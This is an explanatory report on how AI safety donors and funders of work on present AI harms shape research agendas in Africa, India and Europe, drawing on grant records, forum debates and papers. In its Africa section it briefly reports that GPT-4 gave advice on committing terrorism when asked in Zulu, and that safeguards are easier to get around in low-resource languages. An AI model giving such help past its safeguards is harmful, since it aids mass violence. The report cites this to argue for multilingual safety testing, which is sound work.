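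If a donor refuses nearly everyone, a few refusals of work on present harms are weak evidence that it avoids the subject. A donor that funded 5% of proposals regardless of subject would have a 36% chance of refusing the first 20 proposals on present harms. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 60 straight refusals. Nobody outside the donors' offices has a list that long, and groups that study present harms may not apply to AI safety donors at all.

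Donors may still steer groups' agendas even if Muehlhauser is right about wrong guesses. A director in Delhi whose proposal to study welfare payments is rejected because of its budget may conclude that the donor disliked the subject. If she proposes tests of advanced models the following year, the donor has changed her agenda without meaning to.

### Whose preferences decide

Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes liked projects that Good Ventures didn't want to fund. Muehlhauser and Habryka disagreed about how often other donors funded these projects instead. Habryka thought most went unfunded, though he said he wouldn't be surprised if 60% found money. Muehlhauser acknowledged that other donors turned down most individual recommendations, but said the groups his team recommended often found funding eventually.

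Habryka and Muehlhauser's disagreement over Good Ventures' share, which Habryka put at about 95%, was partly about what to count. Habryka left out money that other donors would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice. He also counted every cause, including global health, and estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. A 5% share from other donors would then be about $32 million. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on global catastrophic risks in the past year alone. Both claims could be roughly right, since $32 million is 5% of the money for all causes but would be 14% of the money in a field where Good Ventures gave $200 million.

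Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the organization began a major change of direction in 2024, when it started advising other donors on a larger scale.

More donors would help a group with unusual interests only if those donors were open to funding such interests. Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as among the most flexible of the AI funders his organization advised. He meant this as a defense, but it suggests that a group Good Ventures turned down because of the subject of its work would have trouble finding a more accommodating donor among the others.

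The best-documented limit on Good Ventures' giving is political. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. Habryka argued that this gave founders a strong reason not to work with American conservatives. Muehlhauser replied that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, for such work but too few good projects to spend it on. Habryka had a stake in the argument because Good Ventures had stopped funding his organization, Lightcone.

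This limit may matter little in Europe. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supported Civita, a Norwegian think tank, in developing aid policy with conservative lawmakers. Habryka answered that his complaint was about American politics and that "right of center" means something quite different in Norway.

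### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which accounted for less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said its leaders had been covering too many subjects, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default.

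Good Ventures didn't name the areas it wouldn't fund, so the public list comes mostly from grantees and forum participants. It includes wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, but not present harms from AI. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures would also not fund research into whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which his staff had wanted to explore.

Moskovitz discussed the decision at length on the forum. He said that grants caused him stress and took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and that he had less of these to spare. He could accept this for causes he felt strongly about, but he hadn't been convinced that insects should take priority over chickens, cows or pigs. He said he would "choose to be less legible" rather than explain specific decisions, because critics used any additional information as a new line of attack.

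That leaves grantees to guess what the donor will fund, and its preferences can soon change. In October 2025, Berger's organization reported that Good Ventures was again open to proposals on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy. A researcher who stopped working on digital minds in 2024 to please this donor would have had to return to the topic 16 months later.

The withdrawals are also a small natural experiment, because these groups lost money for reasons that the donor said had nothing to do with the quality of their work. In the same forum discussion, several of them described what happened next:

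- The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80% to 90% of its income. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fill the gap through the end of 2026, and the group kept working on shrimp.
- Rethink Priorities, a research organization that covers many causes, found money from the same fund for its work on insects. Its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.
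- Scientists who study insect welfare got a new organization, the Arthropoda Foundation, to coordinate their funding, but it hadn't yet replaced all the money they lost.

None of the three reported changing its subject to regain Good Ventures' funding. But they were answering a public question about lost funding, and a group that had moved to a subject Good Ventures liked would have had little reason to reply. The first two also found another donor to fund the subject Good Ventures had dropped, and a group in Nairobi might not be able to do that.

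The Shrimp Welfare Project would need a new name and largely new expertise to change its subject, but Rethink Priorities could cut one project and move its researchers to another. A European think tank that studies AI, data protection and biotechnology is more like Rethink Priorities, so a donor could change the think tank's mix of work without threatening its survival.

### Grantmaking without a scorecard

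The fullest public account of refusals comes from the former head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied for laws to prevent an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic all declined to fund CAIP despite its focus on catastrophic risk, and it stopped operating in 2025.

In June 2025 he published a survey of the AI safety grantmaking staff at those five funders, based on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a conventional foundation. One person had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, and a few others had worked at mainstream nonprofits in other roles. Biographies can be incomplete, and he had just lost his organization. But he sent the funders an advance copy and said their corrections didn't change his main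 point.

He also found that none of the five had a written scoring system. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but it weighs them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and at one point approved those that averaged at least 2.9, but they had no common rules for assigning scores.

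For comparison, he described the scoring he had used for five years to help American counties award grants for homelessness services. A housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants could see how they had scored and what to improve.

CAIP got much vaguer answers. Open Philanthropy's reasons concerned quality and cost. It praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills and lobbying record, and said it had little money for groups with CAIP's tax status. Longview said only that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter.

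A year after that letter, one of the fund's managers described a worry closer to the critics' charge. He thought CAIP was publicly conflating two problems, unreliable AI in critical systems and deceptive AI that kills everyone. He feared that groups like it would give up a clear and honest message for political influence. CAIP's head replied by citing three recent articles in which the group had openly stated its fear of extinction.

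That exchange is the closest the public record comes to showing a grantmaker discouraging an applicant from talking about less catastrophic harms. The manager objected to mixing up the two problems, which isn't the same as objecting to work on present harms. He also spoke long after the refusal, so his worry may not have caused it. Still, a director who heard his objection would have an obvious reason to talk more about extinction and less about faulty software.

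CAIP's head also wrote that if he had known in 2023 exactly what donors expected, he might have turned down the work or refocused the group to meet their goals. The group already shared the donors' main concern, so refocusing would have changed its methods rather than its subject. But his comment shows that a director can be willing to change plans for a donor, and that he had little information about what donors wanted.

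Without a scorecard, applicants who use past grants to infer what donors want can't check their guesses. Anticipation of donors' wishes then spreads through mistaken guesses, like the Delhi director's, as well as correct ones.

Publishing the scores wouldn't necessarily reduce donors' influence. CAIP suggested, among other ideas, a rubric for advocacy groups' public communications that would measure, among other things, their focus on existential risk. If a rubric gave ten points for that focus, a group that studied welfare algorithms would know exactly how many points it had lost because of its subject. One grantmaker also worried that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. But a group that was turned down because of its budget could see from published scores that it didn't need to change its subject.

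### Requests from Africa and India

Small groups outside the hubs are easier to track on Manifund, where anyone can see what they asked for and how much they raised. Donors there make pledges, and a project receives the money only if the pledges reach a minimum. An unfilled request is weaker evidence than a refusal, because donors may not have read it.

Most of the unfilled requests were for training. AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI* sought money for a free ten-week online course, the first stage of its plan. In *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, Kyalo asked for money to keep the volunteer group running and finish its learners' projects. AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* was a monthly series to prepare future leaders for long-term AI risks.

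Feranmi Williams, who teaches people in Nigeria to use generative AI, had two requests open at once. *SafeAI Global Literacy Initiative* proposed to train 10,000 business owners in safe and ethical use of AI over ten years. *Mitigating Systemic Risks of Unchecked AI Deployment* warned that an "Existential Leak" was forming as businesses in countries with weak regulators adopted AI agents.

The request that dealt most directly with present harms came from researchers at King's College London. Ghoshal and Brandao's *Building a AI Harm Taxonomy for India* proposed workshops with informal workers, farm laborers and slum residents, who would identify how AI systems harm them and help design tests for language models.

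| Who asked | Subject | Amount sought | Last known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety India | Online AI safety course | $6,710 minimum | $0, closed as "Not funded" |
| Kyalo | Running costs, learners' projects | $500 minimum | $0 on 30 January 2026, four weeks before the deadline |
| AI Safety Nigeria | Training and mentoring | $2,500 | $0 on 9 January 2026, four weeks before the deadline |
| Williams | Safe use of AI in business | $3,000 minimum | $0 on 10 January 2026, four weeks before the deadline |
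| Williams | Risks from AI agents | $6,000 minimum | $0 on 9 January 2026, four weeks before the deadline |
| CAIRN | Founder's costs for an institution on frontier AI risk | $27,800 | Unknown |
| Ghoshal and Brandao | AI harms to poor communities in India | About £4,000 | Unknown |

Only AI Safety India definitely failed to get funding. Its course was on a subject that AI safety donors like, and nobody left a comment explaining the result. Donors may have supported the course but disliked its budget, since $6,000 of the $6,710 was for software, including subscriptions to both Zoom and Google Meet.

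Kyalo's request probably failed too. In April 2026, about six weeks after the deadline, Manifund showed a zero balance on her account, though she could have received money and already withdrawn it. Her group had attracted more than 150 applications in its first year and asked for as little as $500. So small a sum can hardly have been the obstacle, but the time a donor would have needed to review the request might have been. *Find Funding Fast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the organizers of a directory of AI safety projects, who think small grants get the least attention from existing funders.

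Williams's two requests, one for a business course and one about an existential threat, are a small test of whether the language of catastrophe attracts money. With four weeks left, the existential request had raised no more than the business course. Williams separately sought $10,000 for an African initiative against generative AI abuse, including AI-generated sexual exploitation. Williams may sincerely see all three as parts of one problem, or may have been trying to find out what donors wanted.

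CAIRN asked for funding to pay its founder, Alex Hakuzimana, for six months of full-time work. The budget was $4,000 a month for living costs, $300 a month for internet access and an AI research tool, and $2,000 to attend an effective altruism conference in New York. The request was still open in June 2026, and no result has become public since. Hakuzimana, a health economist who has advised several African governments, expected that without the money he would have to keep consulting and his plans would slip by 6 to 12 months. He had already paid for his AI governance training with family savings, so a failed request might delay his work on frontier AI without changing his desire to do it.

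Some donors will pay much larger sums for work in Asia. AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* sought at least $60,000 for a meeting of ministers and experts. In January 2026, JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund offered the full $100,000 the group hoped for. That is more than five times the combined minimum of the five unfunded requests in the table.

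In its pitch, AI Safety Asia cited deepfake fraud, which already harms people, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks and disruption of critical infrastructure. So the fund didn't reject a project for mentioning present harms. But the group presented them as crises that could cascade into wider diplomatic or systemic failures, and other founders may learn to describe fraud the same way. The group also had advantages unrelated to its subject, including Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, as keynote speaker and an imminent summit that senior officials would already be attending.

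*Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* was a public appeal for money for a program that had spent seven years helping new researchers outside the Bay Area and London. One former participant credited the camp with starting a project that strengthened the EU's technical standards for AI. The appeal suggests that a program can work on catastrophic risk and have a long record but still not get enough institutional money, though it doesn't establish that any large donor had refused the camp.

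If Ghoshal and Brandao's request also failed, their subject would be only one possible reason. Half of the £4,000 was to pay about 100 participants £20 each, and the other half was for workshop venues, travel and accommodation during six months of fieldwork. A donor might have doubted that so little money could cover so much work. Ghoshal's university already paid for his PhD, and the team was in London, so even if a donor had clearly refused because of the subject, that wouldn't have pushed an Indian organization to change its agenda.

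## American and public money for work on present harms

American foundations outside AI safety pay for work on present harms in Europe and Africa, and so do several governments. These donors could also steer groups, but in the opposite direction.

### A European fund with American partners

The European AI & Society Fund collects money from foundations and grants it to groups that defend people's rights against harmful uses of AI. According to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, the fund has awarded €13.6 million with 20 funders to groups in 27 countries since 2020. It also raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months and may already have paid out some of that money.

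The European AI & Society Fund lists 17 current partners, seven of them American: Ford, Hewlett, MacArthur, Mott, Mozilla, Open Society and AI Collaborative, which belongs to the Omidyar Group. The number rises to eight if Luminate, also founded with eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's fortune, is counted as American. The Dutch Postcode Loterij isn't on the list but has joined with €1 million, so 39% to 44% of the 18 partners are American. Their share of the money could be much higher or lower, because the list doesn't include amounts.

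Every partner joins the steering committee, which helps set the fund's direction, and can also help choose grantees. Some partners have firm views about policy. The European AI & Society Fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* quotes Luminate's policy director as saying that Europe could "chart an alternative path" that puts social justice at the heart of new technologies. Like the AI safety donors, Luminate is paying to give people who share its concerns more say in European policy.

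The fund has also changed what at least one group does. In the European AI & Society Fund's *About Us*, the head of the European Disability Forum credits the fund with the forum's first full-time AI policy officer. The forum used to rely on digital rights groups for guidance and now contributes to AI policy itself. This is clearer evidence of steering than anything in the AI safety donors' grant records, although it comes from a testimonial on the fund's own website, and the forum might have hired someone after ChatGPT's release anyway. Few people would object to this steering, since the officer works on how AI affects disabled people and so helps the forum pursue its existing mission.

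Other grantees' AI work depended on the money too. The European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees, which then numbered about 30, for *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). Many expected that without further grants they would cut their AI work sharply or stop it. Such cuts could reflect a lack of money for staff rather than a lack of interest.

The survey also found that two thirds of the grantees had money from at least one of the fund's partners as well as from the fund itself, and that they relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate for core costs. Several worried that these foundations were rethinking their strategies. Grantees most wanted core funding for several years at a time. The fund kept their answers confidential because they feared losing grants if they spoke openly about fundraising. Habryka described the same fear among Good Ventures' grantees.

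The European AI & Society Fund reports in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) that it received 325 proposals for 15 grants to hold people accountable for harmful uses of AI. About three quarters of the applicants were social justice groups whose main mission isn't technology. Some had probably worked on AI for years, while others may have started planning such work because a grant was available. Finding out what happened to the 310 unsuccessful proposals would help tell these groups apart.

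The same few foundations appear repeatedly in this part of European philanthropy. EDRi, a Brussels network of digital rights groups, thanks 14 foundations and funds for supporting it in 2025. Seven of them are partners in the European AI & Society Fund, which is also on the list, so EDRi's income is less diverse than the list suggests.

Some groups take money from both kinds of American donor. interface's *Financial Transparency* lists Hewlett, Luminate and Coefficient Giving among the Berlin think tank's five largest funders in 2024. Coefficient supported the think tank's work on the chip industry, its data science unit and its core costs. The German Mercator Foundation supported all three too, so the chip work didn't depend on Coefficient alone. Mercator also funded work on present harms, including surveillance and digital rights.

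### Two groups in Nairobi

Nairobi has a group on each side of the divide, the ILINA Program and the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University. The Hewlett Foundation's *Strathmore University* (2022) records a two-year grant of $300,000 for CIPIT's work on data governance. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law* (2025) records a three-year grant of $200,000 that runs to September 2028.

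CIPIT's mission is to produce and share knowledge about intellectual property and information technology, with an emphasis on African law, policy and human rights. Hewlett pays for evidence and analysis that governments in East and West Africa can use to write rules on data and privacy. ILINA mainly trains researchers, but it also produces papers, including one in which Abungu and colleagues urge people to influence the companies that build highly capable AI. CIPIT's intended readers are mostly African officials, while ILINA's include AI developers abroad.

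CIPIT's and ILINA's agendas match their donors' preferences, but this is very weak evidence that the donors set those agendas. If one group works on each subject and each donor prefers a different one, assigning the donors by coin toss would produce a match half the time. Five such pairs would all match by chance only once in 32 tries, but they would also match if donors chose groups that already shared their preferences. CIPIT and ILINA also differ in ways unrelated to their donors. For example, CIPIT belongs to a university and has a broader legal mission.

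The comparison shows that American money in Nairobi doesn't all support the same agenda. It also weakens the claim that a Kenyan group must turn to AI safety donors, though it can't show that Ford or Hewlett would fund any particular newcomer.

Hewlett's records also hint at steering. An earlier grant paid CIPIT to consolidate its data governance work in a new research center. It was one of a cluster of grants to strengthen African institutions in this field, made under Hewlett's own strategy on evidence and policymaking. CIPIT already worked on data governance, so Hewlett seems to have chosen a suitable group and then helped it grow in the direction the strategy favored. Critics describe Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety groups in much the same way.

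ILINA received $369,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, more than either of CIPIT's two grants. But much larger sums go to digital rights elsewhere in the region. The Ford Foundation's *General support for advancing digital rights in Eastern and Southern Africa* (2024) commits $3.3 million over five years to CIPESA, a technology policy center in Kampala. The Hewlett Foundation's *Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa* (2024) gives the same center $500,000 over two years. Ford's grant is more than twice the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to the Simon Institute, though slightly smaller per year. CIPESA can also spend Ford's money on digital rights work unrelated to AI.

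### Governments as donors

Public money pays for the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at the University of Cape Town in September 2025. fundsforNGOs, a news site about grants, reports that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) jointly fund it. The hub is meant to bring African priorities into global discussions of AI safety and to support peace, democracy and inclusive development.

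That agenda doesn't fit neatly under either present harms or catastrophic risk, and private donors may still affect it. Canadian and British taxpayers pay for the hub, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's priorities could reach it through the Cape Town fellowship, whose organizers hoped to inform the hub's research. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Governments also choose which research subjects to fund. IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025) gave researchers about six weeks to propose studies of AI's social and economic effects in Africa. An economist in Nairobi who had planned to study something else would have had the same reason to change her plans as a policy group that reads Coefficient's calls.

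Public donors also coordinate with private ones. The FCDO and IDRC set up a collaborative with the Gates Foundation and the German aid agency GIZ, and its members commit to a common vision of AI for development. This can prevent duplicated projects, but it can also lead all four to reject a researcher whose idea doesn't fit the vision.

### Who funds the critics

AlgorithmWatch's main funders are all German. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* names four that each provided more than 10% of its budget in 2025. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in Germany's official register of lobbyists, gives the amounts:

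| Funder | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Federal ministry for education, families and youth | €420,000–430,000 |
| Alfred Landecker Foundation | €270,000–280,000 |
| Schöpflin Stiftung | €270,000–280,000 |
| Stiftung Mercator | €230,000–240,000 |

Together they supplied about 60% of the €2.01 million in income shown in AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026). Smaller grants provided roughly €700,000 more. AlgorithmWatch doesn't name those donors in the statement but says its grants come from Germany and abroad, so some of the money could be American.

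AlgorithmWatch depends less on a single donor than the Shrimp Welfare Project did, but it isn't financially secure. Its largest source, the ministry, provides about a fifth of its income. Its retained earnings of about €604,000 would cover three to four months of spending.

The lobbying register gives slight evidence that AlgorithmWatch is independent of its government funder. The group takes money from one federal ministry while campaigning against proposed laws that would give the federal police new powers of biometric surveillance. It also wants a national ban on remote biometric identification in public places. A group that feared losing its government grant might have kept quiet, though a different ministry is responsible for the police. The campaign does not show whether AlgorithmWatch is independent of the foundations that fund it, because they may be paying it to do this kind of work.

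Research ICT Africa, where Liz Orembo works, has stronger American ties. It lists Open Society, Mozilla and the Canadian and Swedish governments' development agencies among its long-standing donors. Its largest known American grant is the Gates Foundation's *Research ICT Africa* (2021), which commits $2,999,490 over 62 months, until about the end of 2026, for surveys of digital inclusion and inequality with a focus on gender. That is about twice the largest AI safety grant to a non-hub group in the earlier table.

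The subject was not new to Research ICT Africa, which says it has worked on the digital economy for two decades. Gates therefore appears to have selected a group that already worked on the subject. A later arrangement is harder to classify. In *RIA to collaborate with Gates Foundation to strengthen AI research* (2023), the group announced that Gates had appointed it to help other recipients of the foundation's AI grants assess benefits, risks and ethics. The work suits the group's expertise, but Gates chose the projects, and a group that advises a donor's grantees may find it awkward to criticize them.

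None of this discredits Orembo's argument about deployment risks. Her concern about people excluded by digital systems fits the work her organization did before the Gates grant, so it would be unfair to attribute her views to the foundation. It would also be unfair to attribute ILINA's views to its funders, since Abungu was teaching effective altruism before his first known grant.

### Comparing the sums

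The largest commitments to work on present harms aren't limited to one region. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work on auditing AI systems, describe several of them in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026). Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years to a "people-centered" future for AI. Current AI started at the 2025 Paris summit with $400 million. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also estimate that donors spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development.

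| Money | What it covers | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen AI safety funders | AI safety, worldwide | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| AI for development | Mostly poorer countries, including building AI systems | $350–600 million |
| Humanity AI | Public-interest work on AI | $100 million on average |
| European AI & Society Fund | Groups in Europe | €2.4 million of new grants in 2025 |

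The ratio of the first row to the last, which is in the hundreds, doesn't measure how much more money AI safety has than work on present harms, because the first row includes huge grants to laboratories in California and the last covers one fund in one region. Development money isn't a good comparison either, since a chatbot for farmers may reduce no harm from AI and may even cause some.

In Europe, by contrast, the 14 AI safety grants to European groups in the earlier table total about $6.2 million, less than half of what the European AI & Society Fund has awarded since 2020. The table is incomplete, so this doesn't prove that present harms get more money there. But a donor's worldwide dominance is a poor guide to what funding a group in Warsaw or Madrid can apply for.

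### What this money leaves out

More money for work on present harms doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the systems that cause them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years, and no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa. The three academic audits they found in India tested commercial face and speech recognition, not the systems used to decide who receives welfare payments.

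An audit that their own organization, Eticas, conducted for a government in Latin America shows how a system's errors can go unnoticed. The system rated 3.9 million children to help officials find those at risk. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But the system was predicting which children would enter a program that separated them from their families, and only about 3 in 1,000 did. At the threshold officials used, it missed 27% of these children. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

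Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in these regions that makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. They include Humanity AI, whose early grants went to work such as policy research, advocacy and journalism, among the funders without this condition. Some donors pay for checks voluntarily. GIZ, for example, funded 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. One included advice to a Ugandan coffee project to balance the number of men and women in its training data.

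Eticas sells audits, so it would profit if donors required them, and much of the paper's evidence comes from Eticas's own work. Still, the paper's claim about conditions is easier to check than most claims about donors' influence, because a single funder that requires audits would refute it.

As a remedy, they propose that donors steer more. They want donors to require evaluation in every grant that pays for an AI system and, before anyone knows the results, to secure the right to publish them. They expect auditors to appear once somebody has to hire them, much as American securities law created work for financial auditors in the 1930s. They add the condition that evaluators be based where the systems operate, so that donors don't export another Northern agenda.

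## What the groups in Africa, India and Europe work on

If donors pull groups toward catastrophic risk, the groups' publications should focus more on it as the money grows. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the subjects that the ILINA Program in Nairobi has said it wants its research fellows to study, which it has described for two different cohorts.

### ILINA's changing topics

ILINA Program's list of research questions for its 2025 fellowship was mostly about extreme outcomes. It asked for research on how to make governments more concerned about existential risk, prevent large-scale biological attacks, and use existing law against catastrophic risks, and on how poorer countries could push AI development in a safer direction. Fellows could concentrate on a region such as sub-Saharan Africa, but none of the questions was about a harm that AI was already doing there.

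The governance list for the fifth cohort is undated but probably from 2026, because it links to the preview of an Anthropic product that came out that year. ILINA puts African policymaking first among the list's seven areas. Fellows can collect data on how AI affects African countries and turn it into advice for governments. They can also study what a country should change if it borrows from the EU's AI Act, or test how people could misuse AI for surveillance and censorship. The list does not include the word "existential", which appears three times in the 2025 list.

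African policymaking and local evidence did become more prominent, though less than the new vocabulary suggests. ILINA wants policies that fit "AI safety objectives" and still lists biological and chemical hazards. Its area on threats to the Global South concentrates on harms that would not occur without frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. This would exclude credit scoring by older software, even if it shut many informal workers out of finance.

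This is close to a before-and-after test, but the funding record has gaps. ILINA's known donors up to 2025 all come from effective altruism or AI safety, and neither list names a funder. By 2026, four ILINA researchers also gave an affiliation with the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the British and Canadian governments fund. So ILINA may have moved toward local evidence while its donors stayed the same, or public funders who wanted African priorities may have encouraged the move.

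Either way, a group that AI safety donors had supported for years began to talk less about extinction, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But the evidence is only two short documents from one group, and some AI safety donors were themselves becoming interested in regional work, as the Astralis and Macroscopic call on middle powers shows.

### Catastrophe on an African scale

ILINA's research is an example of this mixture of subjects. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests can miss dangers in Africa because most testers design them for richer places. For example, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so a safeguard that depends on a person watching a screen may fail there. Five of the paper's nine authors work at ILINA.

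They call a risk from frontier AI severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses worth 5% of a country's GDP. They compare this threshold with those of AI companies and two American states:

| Who set the threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
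| California | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of the country's GDP |

Using a percentage makes a large difference for small economies. A $200 billion disaster would cost Britain about 6% of its annual output, and the government could borrow much of what it needed to recover. The same disaster would cost Kenya about 150% of its output and might require decades of international help. Under the 5% rule, the threshold is about $180 billion for Britain, close to the companies' figure, but $6.5 billion for Kenya and only about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

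The African threshold for deaths is much higher than the American states' thresholds. A failure that killed 60 people in a day would meet California's definition but not the African one. Ireri and colleagues based the number on recent wars and political crises in Africa, such as the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

They divide a risk into three parts to explain how it becomes a disaster. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do damage, and the exposure is where the two meet. Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The hazard was the same disease everywhere, and the campaign used much the same method everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The vulnerability there was that health systems were too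 weak to treat existing cases while money went to eradication, and the exposure was the many areas that had both malaria and very little health care. Trying to control the disease might have worked better than trying to eliminate it.

Someone who tests only what an AI model can do makes the same mistake, because the test covers the hazard and leaves out the other two parts. Orembo reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing model risks from deployment risks.

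But Ireri and colleagues add two conditions that exclude most of the harms she describes. The harm must come suddenly, and it must be one that would not have happened without frontier AI. Suppose an AI assistant in African clinics recommends the wrong dose of a common drug. The hazard is the bad advice, the vulnerability is a shortage of staff who could catch the error, and the exposure is the number of patients treated on that advice. The case would count as severe if 2,000 people died because of it within three months, but probably not if the same number died over ten years, because Ireri and colleagues treat slow harms as a social impact that needs other methods.

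The example is plausible. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. But while the taxonomy adapts catastrophic risk to African conditions, it leaves out most present harms. Digital identity programs that exclude people from services seldom cause thousands of sudden deaths, and police can run facial recognition cameras without a frontier model.

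It does cover some dangers that a tester in San Francisco might overlook. For instance, someone could use AI to write incitement aimed at local ethnic divisions and spread it by radio or text message to people who have never used a chatbot. Ireri and colleagues found nothing distinctively African about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They think African languages and conditions are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere.

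The only declared funding is British and Canadian government support for one author, Jonathan Shock. ILINA presumably paid its own researchers, so AI safety donors probably supported the work too.

### Another African agenda

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), the discussion paper that Samuel Segun presented at the webinar described earlier, has a different idea of the subject. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the same three headings as the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. That report's examples include biological attacks and loss of control over AI. Neither is among the key risks in the center's summary, which include:

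- deepfakes in elections, surveillance and online gender-based violence
- bias, and unreliable models trained on Western data
- lost outsourcing jobs and growing piles of electronic waste

The center's plan begins with human rights. It also proposes an African AI safety institute, tests in at least 25 African languages, public education about AI and a yearly forum under the African Union.

Comparing these two papers shows that African researchers disagree about what AI safety should cover, but it can't show why, or prove that a group's funding determines its subject. The center's announcement names no funder, and the only declared funding for the ILINA paper comes from governments.

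One piece of work can also cover both subjects. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) points out that language models tend to make more false claims in African languages than in English. Users can also get around the models' safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. An evaluator who fixes that problem helps make the product as safe for Zulu speakers as for everyone else, and also removes a way to get help with mass violence.

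Wiaterek and colleagues discuss bias, disinformation and possible human extinction within a few paragraphs of each other. They think African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to other risks. They want a new body, the Africa AI Council, to set up a permanent regional task force on AI safety and security, and suggest that it build on existing groups, including Abungu's own.

Even when topics overlap, they compete for researchers' time. A researcher who tests a model in Zulu has to decide whether to ask it about explosives or about applying for a loan. If a donor pays only for the questions about explosives, the research could look local but leave out what most Zulu speakers use the model for.

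### India

There is little evidence from India. The table of grants lists only the $7,000 course in Hyderabad, and AI Safety India's own course went unfunded. Carnegie India, which belongs to the American Carnegie Endowment, and NatStrat, which published its report in New Delhi, have both written on the subject, but neither think tank is in the table.

Carnegie India's researchers began arguing for a national AI safety institute in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected Indian companies to support one because domestic testing could help them avoid burdensome regulation and make their products easier to sell abroad. India had also signed international statements endorsing such institutes. A month later, in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) outlined a possible Indian institute after talking to people in industry, government and civil society who wanted to prioritize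 safety. Trade and diplomacy can therefore lead a think tank to work on AI safety even if its staff never think about human extinction.

*India's AI Gambit* (2026), a report by the think tank NatStrat, criticizes India's national strategy for still centering on social inclusion and economic change while other powers use AI for scientific discovery and strategic dominance. The think tank wants the government to add sovereignty, science and security to its aims. Rivalry with other countries is enough to explain this position, though if an AI safety donor had paid for the report, critics could cite it as a clear case of money pulling a group away from local problems.

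A public debate in the autumn of 2026 about slowing AI development gives a better idea of what Indians argue about. In September several heads of American AI companies backed a slowdown in developing frontier models. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) reports that India's IT ministry saw no reason to pause, because the country is not at the frontier and works mainly on applications and models for its own population. The government is supporting 20 proposals for Indian models, eight of them for small language models. The ministry didn't dismiss the safety concerns, though, and is tightening the rules on reporting AI-related security incidents.

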